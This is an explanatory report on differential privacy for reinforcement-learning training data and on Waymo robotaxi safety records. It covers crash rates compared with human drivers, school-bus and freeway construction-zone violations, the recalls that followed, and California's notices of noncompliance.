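For training data, the main formal protection is differential privacy. It limits how much any one record can affect what a computation produces. Fan, Wattenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs, a randomised procedure M must satisfy

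P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit. Suppose δ is zero and some output has a 10% probability without a patient's record. Adding the record can raise this to at most 11.1% if ε = 0.1, or 74% if ε = 2. Developers typically achieve the guarantee by capping each record's influence and adding random noise.

The value of ε works as a budget because the privacy losses from separate releases add up. If a hospital publishes ten statistics about the same patients with ε = 0.1 each, the total is at most 1. A hospital with a yearly budget of 1 would have to refuse to publish an eleventh. However, further processing of a private output uses none of the budget, so a hospital can consult a policy trained with differential privacy any number of times without revealing more about the training records.

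In reinforcement learning, the designer must decide what counts as one record. If a guarantee of ε = 0.1 covers a single time step, a patient with 20 steps in the data may have a total ε of 2. Neighbouring steps are also closely related, so hiding one lactate reading achieves little when the readings before and after it remain visible. Fan and colleagues argue that protecting each step separately is therefore insufficient, while protecting whole trajectories makes the data much less useful. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) aims for the stronger guarantee, which covers everything one person contributes over repeated interactions.

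Noise can also push a policy over a safety limit. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (2024) avoids this in a simulated decision problem, but the policy's expected reward fell by 18.35% with ε = 2 and by 9.45% with ε = 3. The paper describes ε = 2 as strong privacy, although it permits the rise from 10% to 74%. *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) also satisfies the safety constraint, but its experiment protected information about which states were hazardous rather than a patient's record.

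Differential privacy cannot replace the rules on reading and disclosure. It does not establish that the hospital had a lawful purpose for using the records in training. It is also unsuitable for the data of the patient the agent is treating, because the agent needs that patient's actual potassium level, without added noise, to choose a safe dose.

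## What robotaxi violations show about averages and single decisions

Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week on public roads, enough to judge their record by injuries or by broken rules. Driverless cars from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes.

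### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows Waymo's comparison of their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
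| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require every operator to file, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

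Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study with similar methods in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

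The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles, and there are too few miles overall to judge deaths separately. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would set. The figures also exclude rule violations that don't end in a crash.

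### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that displays flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

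By early December, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

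Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was already designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a version that predicted the behaviour of other road users differently. This version could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way. In rulebook terms, the software ranked keeping clear of the bus above staying stopped for it. The fix reversed that priority, and Waymo finished installing it on 17 November.

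Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. In January, its safety chief told a television station that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If there were 2,000 a week during those seven weeks, the total would be about 14,000, with one citation for roughly every 1,170 encounters. A fleet with that record would satisfy an average limit of 0.001 citations per encounter, even though it had illegally passed 12 buses.

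The violations continued after the recall. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the count at 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, four months before Waymo widely deployed the faulty version, so the cause given in the recall may not explain every case.

At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them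 before the Waymo car.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the software fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars broke the rule.

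Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could have happened mostly between November and March. But a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo also had repeated trouble with construction zones. In the Phoenix area, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from a federal filing.

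Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the cars could enter freeway construction zones. Either they put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or they failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and later resumed freeway rides.

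The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake them. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

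On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. It called their driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into construction zones. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Eleven incidents in six weeks may be a small share of all freeway trips, but they involved the same fault that Waymo had tried to fix in June.

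Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Rides on surface streets continued. Before Waymo's driverless cars can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline.

On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent fix, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

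### Directions from police officers

A second recall filed that day concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

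An officer's order to stop remains in force when the officer is out of sight. As with a stop sign, the state must therefore record past events, in this case the last order and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

### California's notices of noncompliance

Until July 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car, because a traffic citation had to go to a licensed human driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because nobody was driving.

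Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" instead, as the Los Angeles Times explains in *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The company must report the details to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in more serious cases. The DMV then reviews the incident. If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The DMV can also limit where the cars drive, how fast and under what conditions, as Jacobs explains in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

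Each notice records one violation, however many lawful miles the fleet has driven, but together the notices can reveal a pattern. Phil Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a documented record lets the DMV act on repeated violations. The DMV did so when it imposed the freeway restriction, citing the recurrence of the incidents.

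The notices are an incomplete record because an officer has to learn of a violation and decide to report it. More police attention could therefore produce more notices even if the cars drove no worse. The number of notices is also a poor measure of how a fleet compares with human drivers. For school buses, a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the recall report includes no figures. The five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin suggest that human drivers do not reliably stop for school buses.

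### Fewer injuries, or no forbidden acts

Traffic rules exist largely to prevent injuries, which is the case for judging the fleet by its crash rate. Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human average. At two million miles a week, average human drivers would have about six more injury crashes each week than Waymo's cars.

Rule violations can also be a poor guide to harm. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The statistics count this as an injury crash whether or not the car broke a rule. NHTSA is investigating, among other things, whether the car obeyed the speed limit.

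But it is hard to judge the danger of a particular forbidden act from the crash rate. Suppose none of the 32 school-bus violations counted by late January led to a collision. With so few cases, the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as one in ten. It is probably much lower, but nobody should let cars illegally pass more buses to find out.

The fleet's average can also hide a fault in the latest software, because Waymo's crash comparison combines years of good results across every version since the service began. Many cars run the same software, so Waymo's September 2025 release put one fault into about 3,000 cars, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one. Shared software also makes repairs faster, and Waymo updated the whole affected fleet within two weeks.

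On freeways, the crash comparison offers no defence at all, because it covers only surface streets.

Regulators can usually restrict some driving without stopping the whole fleet. Austin's schools asked for a pause only while children were using the buses, and California stopped freeway driving but allowed other rides. Such narrow restrictions preserve most of the reduction in injuries. Regulators can reasonably use the crash rate to decide whether driverless cars should be on the road at all, and use repeated violations to decide how to restrict them.

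### Where the failures arose

These incidents test how people measure the safety of a fleet. They do not test any algorithm for learning under constraints, because the known causes lie in several parts of the system:

| Incident | Reported cause | Where the failure arose |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | The car moved to avoid blocking the bus | Prediction and planning |
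| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Remote staff |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | The car put other hazards first or did not recognise the zone | Planning or perception |
| Hand signals, 8 May 2026 | The car moved after losing sight of the officer | Probably memory or planning |

The causes of the school-bus incidents after the fix are still under investigation. The December recall report does not describe how Waymo trained its planner, so the violations are not evidence that a budget on total cost failed or that a limit at every step would have worked.

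An instantaneous constraint might have prevented the first group of school-bus violations. The cars had already recognised the bus and were yielding to it, so a rule that no other goal could override would have kept them still. The constraint would not have helped on 12 January if the system had accepted the assistant's "No", or in a construction zone that a car failed to recognise. In both cases the system would have calculated a constraint cost of zero, as it would after misreading a red light.
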